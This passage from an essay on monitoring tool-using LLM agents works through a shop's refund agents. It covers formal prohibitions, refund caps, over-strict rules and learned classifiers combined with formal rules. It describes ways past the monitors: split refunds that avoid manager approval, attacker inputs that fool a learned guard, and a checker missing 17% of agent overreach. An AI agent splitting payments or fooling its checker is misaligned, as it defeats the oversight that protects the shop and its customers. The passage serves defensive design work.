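De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened their critique of program verification with a version of this problem from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He imagined someone offering a precise definition meant to match a vague intuition, and asked, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" Rosser thought intuition was the final authority.

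Checking is still useful despite the regress, because a second statement can help without being complete. Suppose the shop's owner writes that no customer should receive more in money and goods than they paid for. A solver could compare this sentence with the three rules and find a trace in which a customer gets both a replacement and a refund. The disagreement shows that either the sentence or the rules are wrong but, as Smith notes about programs and specifications, it doesn't show which, so a person still has to decide.

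Agreement between the two statements is weaker evidence, because both may omit the same case. If two people each have a 30% chance of forgetting about replacements and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both forget is 9%. But two managers at the same shop have dealt with the same customers and probably forget the same things, which would make the chance higher.

In practice, the regress stops when a person judges a concrete case. The managers don't need another definition to see that the widow should get her money. Lahiri relies on this when he proposes asking users about individual examples. But their answers cover a finite number of cases, while the policy applies to every trace the agent could produce.

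The answer may also depend on who gives it. Smith describes a chain of instructions that runs from a public that wants peace, through a president, a defence department and several contractors, to a technician who writes a program to distinguish two volts from four. He asks whose intention the program has to match. At the shop, the owner may want loyal customers while the finance manager wants less fraud, so they could disagree about the same refund.

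### Prohibitions that need no complete model

Some rules are useful even though nobody can write down everything the shop wants. A single prohibition P is harmless as long as it satisfies `I ⊨ P`, the half of mutual entailment that protects acceptable traces. The shop only has to be sure that no acceptable trace breaks the rule, which doesn't require describing them all. "The refund agent never changes its own policy" probably qualifies, and so does a ban on reading staff salaries.

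Narrow prohibitions suit what Smith, following the computer scientist Terry Winograd, calls systematic domains, where people have already clearly defined the relevant objects and their properties. His examples include warehouse inventories and the flight paths of planes approaching an airport. Payments are another good candidate because each has an amount and a destination.

A prohibition can also limit the damage from mistakes that nobody has foreseen. Suppose the shop caps total refunds across all agents at $20,000 a day. Split refunds, false claims and any other tricks can then together cost at most $20,000 in refunds a day, even though the cap doesn't detect them.

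But the loss that the cap allows may still be large, and the cap doesn't prevent an email that tells a customer to keep using a dangerous machine. Even a simple prohibition may also need exceptions. For example, refunding 200 recalled kettles at $300 each would cost $60,000, so the agents would have to stop about a third of the way through, even if the shop wanted to refund them all. To prevent more harm with a prohibition, the shop has to know more about which cases it would accept.

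### Strict rules and amendments

When the managers are unsure, they can choose the stricter rule. The shop can fix a delay to the café's $6 refund more easily than a payment to a thief. Overly strict rules therefore often do little lasting harm when they are wrong, though less work gets done and customers get impatient.

Blocking an action isn't always safe, however. Suppose a rule meant to prevent spam limits the agent to 50 customer emails an hour. If the shop needs to warn 200 buyers about a fire risk, the last group would get the warning three hours after the first. Stricter rules also send more requests to managers, who may spend less time on each, which would make an approval weaker evidence that a manager considered the request and agreed with it.

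Somebody with the power to override the rule can help in such cases, but Smith describes a dilemma. People can make mistakes too, as the operators did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Designers who exclude them can be more confident about how the system will behave, but then nobody can correct its mistakes.

The shop can also amend a written policy. After the split refund, anyone can point to the rule that allowed it and propose a better one. Smith notes that people often discover how good their model was only when they act on it, and that this requires them to notice the result and be able to recover from small failures.

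Agents work so fast that small failures can add up before anybody notices. At six actions per claim, the shop's agents handle about 1,000 claims an hour. Suppose customers hear about the split refund and one claim in a hundred is a false claim for $900. The agents would pay out $9,000 an hour on these claims, or $72,000 in an eight-hour day. The amendment protects the shop afterwards, but it doesn't recover the money or help the first victim of an irreversible mistake.

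### Adding a learned checker

A learned checker can judge some of what formal rules leave out. It might detect that two payments of $450 are meant to avoid the manager's approval, or that an email gives dangerous advice. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* concludes from its poor results on R-Judge that rules about structure should be combined with a method that judges meaning.

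FORGE allows the two to work together, because its rules can call a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The shop could write

```
Deny(a) :- SendsOutside(a), DangerousAdvice(a).
```

and have a language model decide whether `DangerousAdvice` is true. The monitor would apply the rule exactly, but the fact it relied on would be a guess.

How the shop combines the two verdicts matters a great deal. It can require both:

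`allow(a) = formal_allow(a) and learned_allow(a)`

The learned checker can then only block more actions, so even if an attacker fools it completely, the formal rules still block everything they would have blocked without it. But if the shop replaces the manager in rule 1 with the learned checker, a mistake by the checker can release a $10,000 refund. The proof about the monitor would still be valid, but `approved` would now mean that a language model had classified the refund as reasonable.

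*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports combining models that handle meaning with independent programs that enforce limits. It also warns that attackers can design inputs that get past a model and its learned guard at once. In that case, the shop would have only its formal rules for protection, and they would still let the dangerous mail go out.

Even without an attacker, the checker misses some cases. Auto mode's checker missed 17% of real overreach by coding agents, and its miss rate on refunds could be higher or lower. The checker also has to guess what the shop wants from the instructions and examples it was given. If asked whether the widow may have the refund on her own card, it will answer, probably based on what shops usually do. This shop's managers might decide differently, but they would have to consider her case first.
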